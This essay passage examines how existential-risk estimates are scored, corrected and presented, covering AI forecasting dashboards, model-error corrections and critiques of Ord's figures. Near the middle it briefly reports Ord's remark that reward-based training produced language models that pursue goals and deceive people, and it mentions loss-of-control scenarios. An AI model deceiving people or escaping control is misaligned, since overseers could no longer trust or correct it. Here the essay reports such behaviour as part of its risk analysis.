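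They reason from G's lowest forecast, ε, which is 0.01 here. G is wrong on only a fraction ε of the questions, and loses little on those. Averaged over all questions, G's disadvantage is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck gives the scores a variance of about 0.1 across questions, so it shifts an average over N questions by about √(0.1/N). For this shift to be smaller than G's disadvantage, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴ (100 million) under the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

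Nearly all of that luck arises because F and G answer different questions, so one of them may get more questions with surprising outcomes. In a tournament where everyone answers the same questions, F and G get identical scores on every question where the true probability is above 1%, so luck on those questions cancels out when their scores are compared. Narayanan and Kapoor do not calculate this case, but it can be calculated from their other assumptions.

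On a question with a true probability q below ε, F's logarithmic score falls behind G's by ln(ε/q) if the event happens and moves ahead by about ε − q if it does not. Averaged over all questions, F loses ε²/4 from events that happen and gains ε²/2 from those that don't, for a net lead of ε²/4 per question. The variance of this lead is also about ε²/4. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

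N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4), so N = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000.

So about 100,000 shared questions would be enough, a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. Only about 1,000 of them (1%) have true probabilities below 1%, and the others don't affect the comparison, so a test limited to rare events would need about 1,000 questions. With the Brier score, the same method gives about 80,000 shared questions, or about 800 if all of them are about rare events. All these figures are rough, since only about five of the rare events would happen.

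Larger overestimates are even easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. They would expect about three to happen, but almost certainly none would. If their forecasts were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. A few hundred rare events would therefore be enough to identify people who overestimate by this much.

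Such a test would still not show whose estimate of extinction to trust, because it can detect a habit but not a mistaken belief about AI. A forecaster who passed it could be convinced by an argument about AI to give it a 1% chance of causing extinction, even if that estimate were ten thousand times too high.

Researchers also could not solve this by asking a thousand questions about AI disasters, because the calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, and many of them would depend on the same few developments. Extinction itself is a single question. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance will have a logarithmic score only 0.01 below that of one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance.

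Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages people to report the upper end of what they believe, because it penalizes underestimates heavily. This is only partly right. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 0.505%, rather than 1%. The mean is about half the upper value and 50 times the lower one, but it is also the number to use when making a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the rule rewards the mean but suggest that the median may be closer to what we intuitively call a person's true belief.

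### Rewards for predicting other people's forecasts

If nobody can grade a forecast against the outcome, organisers can grade it against other forecasts. The 2022 tournament used this idea when it offered a bonus for predicting other participants' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the idea in detail. It proposes dividing people with strong records into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

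Their example is a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them could gain by changing their answer alone, so the prize might reward laziness. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always works hard, and expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer, their best choice is to work hard too.

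A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't would still have a reason to leave it out of their forecast. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams might also agree on their answers in advance, which organisers can discourage by keeping the teams anonymous.

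Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about topics such as the weather, share prices and COVID-19 cases, all with answers by the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first could win prizes for good Brier scores, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third through a lottery that ignored accuracy. The results are median errors, on a scale where lower is better and the lottery group's average is zero.

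| Reward | Error of central forecast | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For central forecasts, rewarding people for matching the panel worked as well as rewarding them for accuracy, though it worked slightly less well for the whole range. Both rewards worked clearly better than the lottery. But the questions covered the next few weeks, and anyone could look up recent figures, so extra work brought people closer to the truth.

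That is much less certain for extinction. The mathematical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* assumes that each person's information is centred on the truth, so it leaves out the shared bias that the tournament's bonus could not correct. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias in one another, but those records come from other kinds of questions.

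Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort makes estimates of AI risk more accurate, because there is so little evidence. They also point out that later forecasters can easily aim for the published medians. A forecaster paid to match other superforecasters can start from the tournament's 0.38% and adjust it slightly. If later panels then gave similar numbers, their agreement would not confirm that the first panel was right.

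### Forecasts made by AI

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of AI models' forecasts of catastrophes. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), it uses the four eligible models that score highest on a combined index of AI benchmarks, with only one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and gives its probabilities with a short explanation. The models make new forecasts every week, and the dashboard reports the median.

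The table compares the forecasts from 10 September 2026 with the human experts' median answers to similar questions in May and June. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Outcome | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any catastrophe by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
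| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two estimates must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, while Opus 5's estimate was at most a third of any other. This agreement is weak evidence, because two companies made all four models and the models can find the same published estimates online. However, the models did not simply copy the human experts, since the models' median was three times as high.

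The main reason to trust AIRO is that AI has become very good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. Models also do not tire, so researchers can ask them for thousands of related forecasts and check whether the answers are consistent.

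In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, disputed the comparison. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they usually discuss and update their forecasts. Half of the test also draws on questions from forecasting platforms, so a model might do well by copying the current market price. Forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten market prices.

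More recent human forecasts support the claim of near-equality. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by about 20 points.

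AI now forecasts short-term events about as well as the best human forecasters, but its record, like theirs, comes from questions with quick answers. Skill at those may not carry over to forecasting extinction, or even to other short-term questions. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. AIRO relies on such questions to estimate how faster AI progress would change the risk. When each model assumed a capability score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast for March 2027, its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42.

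*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. It tested up to 30 models on quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop. One test used measles cases in American states from 1928 to 1962. The models saw the first 12 weeks of each season and forecast the rest. More capable models did better two weeks ahead, but they did worse 20 weeks ahead because they set the top of their range too high. Simulated epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation gave similar results. When a simulated quantity grew in a straight line before it crashed, more capable models did better.

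When one model forecast Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, its output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices. Its central forecast followed the trend anyway and was about seven million times too high, so the error did not come from ignorance of that possibility.

The scoring method can hide this fault. In a test based on a strategy game, Merrill and colleagues graded the whole range of forecasts and found that more capable models did worse. When the researchers used only a Brier score for whether the quantity would pass a single threshold, the same forecasts seemed to improve with capability. ForecastBench also uses scores of that kind, so a model could match superforecasters there and still exaggerate extreme outcomes.

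AI progress is also fast growth that might stop, so AIRO's models may be overestimating the risk, but the evidence for this is indirect. AIRO asks for the probability of an event rather than a range for a growing quantity, and its models are newer than those in the study. In the study, telling the models what they were forecasting removed the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation, and the problem never appeared for influenza. Extrapolating the trend would also have been more accurate than most forecasts of AI progress since 2022. Nobody can therefore use the study to calculate how much to lower AIRO's estimates.

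AIRO will slowly build a record of its own, because it also forecasts smaller harms, such as AI-related incidents that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. But 52 weekly forecasts of the same event are not 52 independent tests, so learning whether the models overestimate rare disasters will take far longer than the weekly schedule suggests.

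## Model error, missing pathways and overlap between risks

Even a forecaster with an excellent record can rely on a flawed argument. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability is only as reliable as the calculation behind it. If scientists calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, readers also need to know how likely the scientists are to have made a mistake.

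### Allowing for a flawed argument

Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The scientists' calculation gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

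The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A reader who is 60% confident that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it were not, should arrive at 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 1%, or about 30%. The correction can move estimates in between either way. If an argument implies a 5% risk and the reader is 90% confident in it, the corrected estimate is 4.5% if the reader would otherwise put the risk close to zero, and 6.5% if they would otherwise put it at 20%.

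Correcting for model error matters most when the estimated probability is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^(−40) that black holes made in the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. Even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that the physics was wrong, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10^(−18), or 10^22 times Mangano's upper limit.

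Fouchier's estimate for his influenza laboratory, less than one escape in 33 billion years, has the same weakness. If his argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the yearly risk in that case is 0.01% (the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range), the overall risk is about one in 10 million a year. That is still small, but at least 3,300 times his estimate.

### How often arguments fail

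Ord and colleagues looked for evidence to estimate P(not A). One study found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious errors must be higher, since many flawed papers stay in print. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

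An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in the calculation. If calculation errors are independent of the other two, the chance that the argument is sound is

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error. One piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, more than a hundred times too young, because his theory was missing a fact nobody yet knew, that radioactive decay heats the planet.

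General error rates are a rough guide at best, because many errors do not affect the conclusion. For example, the apparent misprint in Lipsitch and Inglesby's death toll and the mislabelled row in Righetti's tables leave their main results unchanged. Errors in the model are more worrying. A chance of only 1 in 1,000 that a power law fails beyond the largest recorded epidemic would be hard to defend, since Corral found that another curve fits the same data almost as well.

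Correcting a flaw can also lower the estimate. Physicists calculated that the chance of a collider at Brookhaven in New York producing a form of matter that could consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument ignored a selection effect, which is that people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion. Thomas's argument against the anthropic shadow suggests that the omission may not have been a mistake.

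### The guess inside the correction

P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, is the hardest quantity to estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. The correction therefore depends on a guess. Ord and colleagues largely concede this, writing that we have very little idea what value to use. The table shows how much the guess matters in the two examples above.

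| Risk if the argument is flawed | Calculated risk of one in a billion, 0.1% chance of a flaw | Calculated risk of 50%, 40% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 30.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 34% |

For the low estimate, the answer is nearly proportional to the guess, so the formula gives good reason to distrust the one-in-a-billion figure but no reliable replacement for it. For the high estimate, changing the guess hardly affects the answer, and the reader's confidence in the argument matters far more.

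Ord and colleagues considered whether their reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. This helps with the pencil example, but readers still have to judge how plausible a mechanism must be before they give it a probability of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a trillion. Fodor and Ord would probably disagree about that for both AI and pathogens.

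The best remedy for model error is to have several arguments that could not all fail for the same reason. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments about the black holes it might create. First, they should evaporate. Second, if they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones. Third, if that was also wrong, the survival of very dense stars would limit how fast they could grow. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a million cases. Nobody has a comparable set of arguments for a very low estimate of the risk from AI or engineered pathogens.

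### Routes that nobody has listed

An estimate built from a list of routes to catastrophe leaves out routes nobody has thought of. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord gives the example of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet and ruins harvests. Nuclear weapons had existed since 1945, but scientists identified this danger only in 1982 and 1983, partly through studying dust storms on Mars. Anyone who listed the consequences of nuclear war in 1970 would have missed it.

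Ord allows for missing pathways in his own estimates. He gives climate change about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, mainly because there may be a mechanism he doesn't know about. In another interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, he gives other environmental damage a similar probability. He found it hard to see how particular dangers, such as the loss of pollinating insects, could end civilisation for good, but he thought it too optimistic to be sure that none could.

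Ord's allowance for new dangers is much larger. Michael Aird notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human activities at 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics and about 33 times his figure for nuclear war. Ord adds another 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and lasting dystopias. Aird found both numbers surprisingly high relative to Ord's other estimates.

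The history of nuclear winter is weak support for giving unforeseen dangers a probability as high as 1 in 30, though giving them some probability is reasonable. The mechanism was a real discovery, but Ord says the scientists now working on it do not suggest it could cause human extinction, so a newly discovered route to catastrophe may add little to the risk.

Analysts can also overlook obstacles. If an analyst multiplies the probabilities of each step in a biological attack but misses a step that only a tenth of attackers could complete, the estimate will be ten times too high. Adding an allowance for unknown routes while ignoring unknown obstacles would therefore bias the total upwards. Analysts have to use judgement to set the size of either correction, because they would already have included any routes or obstacles they could identify.

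### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Ord's estimates are 10% for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, which add up to 13.3%. But some catastrophes could belong to both categories, for example if an attacker used AI to design a pathogen. The chance that at least one of the two causes leads to catastrophe is

P(AI or pathogen) = P(AI) + P(pathogen) − P(both).

If half of the pathogen risk involves AI and both estimates already include that half, the total is 10% + 3.3% − 1.7%, or 11.7%. Every row of the table covers the same possible catastrophes, but the separate risks change depending on how the shared cases are assigned.

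| Where the shared cases go | AI | Pathogens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 10% | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| Pathogens only | 8.3% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Both | 10% | 3.3% | 13.3% |

The estimated risk from AI is six times the risk from pathogens in the top row and two and a half times in the middle row. Two people who agree on the probability of every possible future could therefore still publish different estimates of the risk from AI, if they classify catastrophes involving both AI and pathogens differently. The 2026 panel's division of risk between AI and other causes depends on the same choice.

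Published estimates often lack the information needed to correct for overlap. Aird could not tell whether Ord's 10% for "unaligned artificial intelligence" covers only systems that pursue their own goals or also powerful systems that people deliberately misuse. If it excludes misuse, AI-designed pandemics are counted only under pathogens, and the 13.3% sum of Ord's AI and engineered-pandemic estimates may be about right. If it includes misuse, those pandemics are counted twice and the sum is too high.

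The 2023 essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates about a 12% chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe, assuming that someone builds AGI by 2070. Half of this comes from losing control of an AI system, and the other half from routes such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or more severe. Some cases fit both halves, such as a power-seeking AI that helps cause a nuclear war by undermining people's ability to judge what is true. The essay counts these as loss of control. Someone citing the essay could therefore give "the risk from AI" as 6% or 12%, depending on whether they meant only loss of control.

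Beard and colleagues note that a global catastrophe tends to combine an initial disaster, a breakdown of the systems that would normally contain it, and a failure to take precautions. This is a reason to expect a lot of overlap between risks, and classifying such an event under one cause hides the others.

It is clearer to ask how much the total risk would fall without a given factor. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, and estimates that eliminating the chance of war between great powers would remove about a tenth of it, or about 1 in 60. He warns that such contributions need not add up to the total. For example, suppose a 2% risk requires both an AI that can design pathogens and a supplier that fails to screen orders for genetic material. Removing either factor would eliminate the whole 2%, so their contributions add up to 4%.

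### Estimates that change the risk

An estimate can also change the risk it describes, because alarmed people take precautions. Suppose a catastrophe would have a 20% chance of happening if nobody responded, and people reduce that chance in proportion to the risk they believe they face. If they believe the risk is 20%, they halve it to 10%. If they believe it is 10%, they reduce the original 20% by only a quarter, to 15%. The only estimate that remains correct once everyone believes it is about 13.3%, which leads people to reduce the original risk by a third.

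Real responses to risk estimates are less predictable. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord doubts that we would be much protected by developers' reluctance to finish an AI that was obviously likely to cause a catastrophe. The prospect of mutual destruction gave governments a reason to build nuclear weapons, and if developers' estimates of the risk from AI ranged from 2% to 50%, those with the lowest estimates would be the most willing to go ahead. A frightening estimate could even increase the danger if rival governments took it as a sign that the technology was powerful enough to be worth racing for.

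Ord separates risks that people have reduced from risks that turn out to have been lower all along, and an estimate can fall for either reason. Efforts to cut emissions reduced the risk from climate change, but scientists also found evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, which meant that earlier estimates had been too high. If someone lowers their estimate for AI from 10% to 5% because governments introduced strict rules, the original 10% may have been right when they gave it.

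Comparisons are also misleading when authors assume different levels of precaution. Ord's estimate of one in six accounts for how he expects people to respond to the risks. He thinks the total would be about twice as high, or one in three, if people carried on as they do now. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep working to reduce a risk about as much as they did at the time of the assessment. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, although economic development could also make global systems more fragile.

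Each method has its own usual baseline, which authors often leave unstated:

| Method | Countermeasures built into the number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Those in place when the past events happened | Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism curve |
| Step models | Whatever the author allows for in each step | Righetti's 1.0% a year with AI help, if nobody adds safeguards |
| Surveys | Whatever each respondent expects, unless the question specifies it | The 2026 panel, in which some forecasters expected new rules after smaller disasters |
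| Personal judgement | Whatever the author expects | Ord's one in six |

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for the risk both with and without further action, as the 2025 Delphi study did.

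## How authors justify and present numbers they call imprecise

Many people who publish estimates of existential risk warn that the numbers are rough. The best-known example is Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century as 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 from all causes together. Ord tells readers not to treat these estimates as precise or completely objective.

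### Ord's evidence and caveats

Ord estimates the risk from AI by multiplying two probabilities. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at 20%, which gives 10%. The 50% matches surveys of AI experts and the public. He defended the 20% by arguing that humans control the planet because of mental abilities that such a system would surpass, and that the researchers trying to align AI with human values find the task extremely difficult. A reader who kept his 20% but now thought such AI 90% likely this century would get 18%.

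Ord offers no such calculation for engineered pandemics. He compares them with natural ones, for which humanity's long survival suggests a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. The main difference is that people could try to make a disease that kills everyone. He thinks research accidents contribute little, because the pathogens involved are only somewhat worse than their wild relatives. He worries more about military programmes, and most about small groups that want to wipe out humanity. Such groups have few resources now, but Ord noted that students were using some recent biotechnology breakthroughs about a year after their discovery. These are good reasons to think engineered pandemics are riskier than natural ones, but they don't explain why the risk should be about 300 times as high, rather than 10 or 1,000.

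Ord's 1 in 6 combines all the entries in his table. They add up to 19%, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6. Four entries make up 98% of the sum: AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers, and the mixed group that includes nanotechnology. These four also have the weakest evidence. The evidence on asteroids is stronger, since astronomers think they have found about 95% of the nearby ones between one and ten kilometres across, but Ord's estimate of one in a million for asteroids and comets hardly affects the total.

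According to the table's caption, quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For engineered pandemics, the range is about 1% to 10%. The corrected total would be about 6% if every entry were three times too high, and about 47% if every entry were three times too low. Aird at first thought a factor of three sounded remarkably certain for this topic. A commenter explained that the factor follows from rounding to the nearest power of ten, since the halfway point between two powers is a factor of about 3.2 from each.

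Ord also told 80,000 Hours that an estimate of 2% for AI would not be very different from his 10%, because it takes little evidence to move someone from one to the other. That is reasonable, since evidence about five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one would be enough. But moving from Fodor's 0.05% to Ord's 10% would take evidence about 220 times as likely, so this argument doesn't show that their disagreement is small.

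In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reviewed what had changed but gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the original estimates and thought none had moved very far. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the news on pandemics and AI was mixed. Scientists had developed several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two years, but governments had spent disappointingly little on preparing for future pandemics. He welcomed governments' attention to AI but worried about the race between large companies.

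He also thought it important that language models are not inherently agents (systems that act to achieve goals). This had become less reassuring by November 2025. Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) summarises an interview in which Ord said that training that rewards successful behaviour had produced language models that seek goals and even deceive people.

Coarse rounding makes published estimates stable, but it can hide real changes. Someone whose estimate rises from 4% to 12% would give "about 1 in 10" both times.

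### Whether the book supports 1 in 30

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, examines the arguments about biological risk in Ord's book and concludes that they do not support the estimate of 1 in 30. He quotes Ord at length, so readers can check the objection against Ord's own words.

Ord lists past laboratory escapes and concludes that even the highest level of containment is inadequate for pathogens that could cause a pandemic at least as bad as that of 1918. Thorstad answers that a repeat of 1918 would not be an existential catastrophe. Ord would presumably agree, since he attributes little of the risk to research accidents.

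Ord describes a Soviet bioweapons programme that employed 9,000 scientists. He acknowledges that there is no evidence that anyone has tried to create a pathogen that threatens all of humanity, but suggests that states could seek one as a deterrent. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how little the Soviet programme achieved. A leading expert concluded that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also thinks the suggestion about deterrence needs much more than a sentence of support, because states already have nuclear weapons for that purpose.

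Ord cites the cult Aum Shinrikyo as a small group that wanted to destroy humanity, a claim Thorstad says is false. Ord then asks what will happen once so many people can create a global pandemic that members of such a group are among them. Thorstad replies that questions are not arguments, and that Ord needs to show that biotechnology will give these groups the means to cause an existential catastrophe.

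Thorstad is right that the number doesn't follow from the text. None of the passages he quotes gives a probability of catastrophe from engineered pathogens, or figures from which to calculate one. They would fit 1 in 300 about as well as 1 in 30. Ord could have broken the estimate into parts so that critics could say which part they rejected. He did this for nuclear war, where he multiplied a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance that it would end humanity's potential. For example, 1 in 30 could be a one in three chance that someone releases a pathogen designed to kill everyone, multiplied by a one in ten chance that it causes an existential catastrophe.

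Ord had already given a partial answer in 2020, when he told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect the book to compel readers to accept his numbers, and that they were not a summary of the few pages he spent on each risk. He included them because he thought readers would want to know what he believed. On this account, Thorstad's point about the text stands but has less force, because the 1 in 30 is a report of Ord's judgement and is useful evidence only to readers who trust that judgement.

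Ord also left out some details on purpose. When the interviewer asked how much he had needed to hold back about the worst possibilities, he replied, "Quite a lot." A full answer to someone who doubts that a pathogen could kill everyone might give attackers ideas. But Ord accepted that nobody should simply trust people who say they have heard frightening things, so his reason for withholding the details doesn't make up for their absence from the argument.

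A commenter on Thorstad's essay defended Ord differently, arguing that the estimate covers the rest of the century and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is today, although nobody could have direct evidence of that yet. This is true, but nobody has direct evidence about the vaccines and detection systems of 2085 either, so the lack of evidence supports a wide range of estimates more than a high one.

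This dispute rests on a disagreement about what probability to start from. Thorstad thinks that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that most experts are sceptical of risks as high as Ord's. Ord thinks a sceptical starting point helps protect science against false discoveries, but that a person forming a belief should start from a realistic one. For AI, he would start with a probability between 5% and 95% that people stop being in charge once something more intelligent exists. One interviewer worried that this reasoning would make every unknown danger alarming. Ord agreed that specific arguments for concern are also needed, and he thinks they exist for AI.

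For engineered pandemics, a reader's final estimate depends largely on the probability they start with. To move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30, they would need evidence about 345 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The passages Thorstad quotes are far weaker evidence than that.

### The case for numbers and the charge of false precision

Ord felt it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book about these risks and describe them only in words. The word "serious" could describe a one-in-a-million risk, such as that of dying on a drive to the shops, which is still high enough to justify wearing a seat belt. It could also describe a 1 in 30 risk, more than 30,000 times as high. Even a very rough number rules out most of the possible meanings.

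Numbers also make it easier to see where people disagree. Thorstad's objection depends on Ord having written 1 in 30, because the same passages might well support "a serious risk". Fodor published his own numbers largely to show how far he disagreed with Ord, and Aird records that he did not want readers to take them very seriously. Other researchers then criticised particular inputs to Fodor's estimates, which they could not have done if he had only called Ord's numbers too high.

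Fodor's *Critical review of The Precipice* adds that the size of the risk matters to Ord's main thesis, that humanity is living through a short period of unsustainable danger. Humanity would have an even chance of lasting about four centuries at a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, and 69 centuries at a risk of 1%. Ord acknowledges that the dangerous period could last a very long time if the risk were only 1%, so he needed at least a rough number to make this argument.

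Another common defence is that decisions imply a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a company refuses to spend $1 million on a precaution that would certainly prevent a possible loss of $1 billion. If it cares only about money, it is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 0.1%. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that avoiding numbers avoids the judgement. But the company would make the same decision whether it put the chance at 0.01% or 0.001%, so the argument is a weak reason for publishing a point estimate.

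Critics argue that a number gives a guess more authority than it deserves. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says the public has to trust the expert's reputation because there is no method to check. This criticism fits Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics quite well, but it fits his 10% for AI less well because he states two inputs to that figure and gives some reasons for each.

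The problem is worst when the number has more digits than anyone could justify. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Taken literally, this gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival, compared with 1 in 1,000 at 99.9%. It seems unlikely that any evidence about AI could distinguish between the two.

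The Conversation's *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) suggests that 1 in 6 is a persuasive choice, because readers might ignore 1 in 100 and either panic at 1 in 3 or dismiss it. Ord's comparison to Russian roulette is vivid, but his separate estimates combine to about 1 in 6, so any wish to persuade would have to have influenced those estimates. He also told 80,000 Hours that perhaps the headline figure should be 1 in 3, his estimate for business as usual. An author who mainly wanted to alarm people would probably have used that figure.

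Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford also describes a mainframe company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without considering what form that power would take. The forecast could have been perfectly accurate without warning the company about laptops and game consoles.

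In the same way, no one could tell from a correct p(doom) of 10% whether to prepare for a pandemic designed with AI's help or for a gradual loss of human control. This is a strong objection to a number given on its own, but a weaker one to an estimate that comes with its steps, since those show what would have to happen. Harford also complains that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. A table that compares all of these risks, like Ord's, could reduce that problem.

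### One belief in five formats

Some of the criticism is about the way an estimate is presented more than the belief behind it. Suppose someone considers three accounts of the risk from engineered pathogens equally plausible. In the first, making a pathogen that could end civilisation remains almost impossible, and the risk this century is 0.1%. In the second, only a large state programme could do it, and the risk is 1%. In the third, many groups could do it, and the risk is 10%.

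| Format | The belief in that format | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 3.7% | How far apart the three accounts are |
| Order of magnitude | About 1 in 10 | Whether the average is nearer 4% or 30% |
| Range | 0.1% to 10% | Which values are more likely |
| Set of probabilities | 0.1%, 1% or 10%, with no weights | That the accounts seem equally plausible |
| Point estimate with confidence | 3.7%, with low confidence, because there is little direct evidence and one discovery could change it greatly | The exact accounts and their weights |

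The point estimate of 3.7% is the average of the three accounts and happens to be close to Ord's 1 in 30. Ord also described his AI estimate as an average over a broad range. Such an average can usually be too high by a much larger factor than it can be too low. Here, the estimate is 37 times too high if the first account is right, but only 2.7 times too low if the third is. Saying that it could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction would therefore be misleading. Aird makes the related point that a risk Ord already rates as high cannot be 100 times higher but could be 100 times lower.

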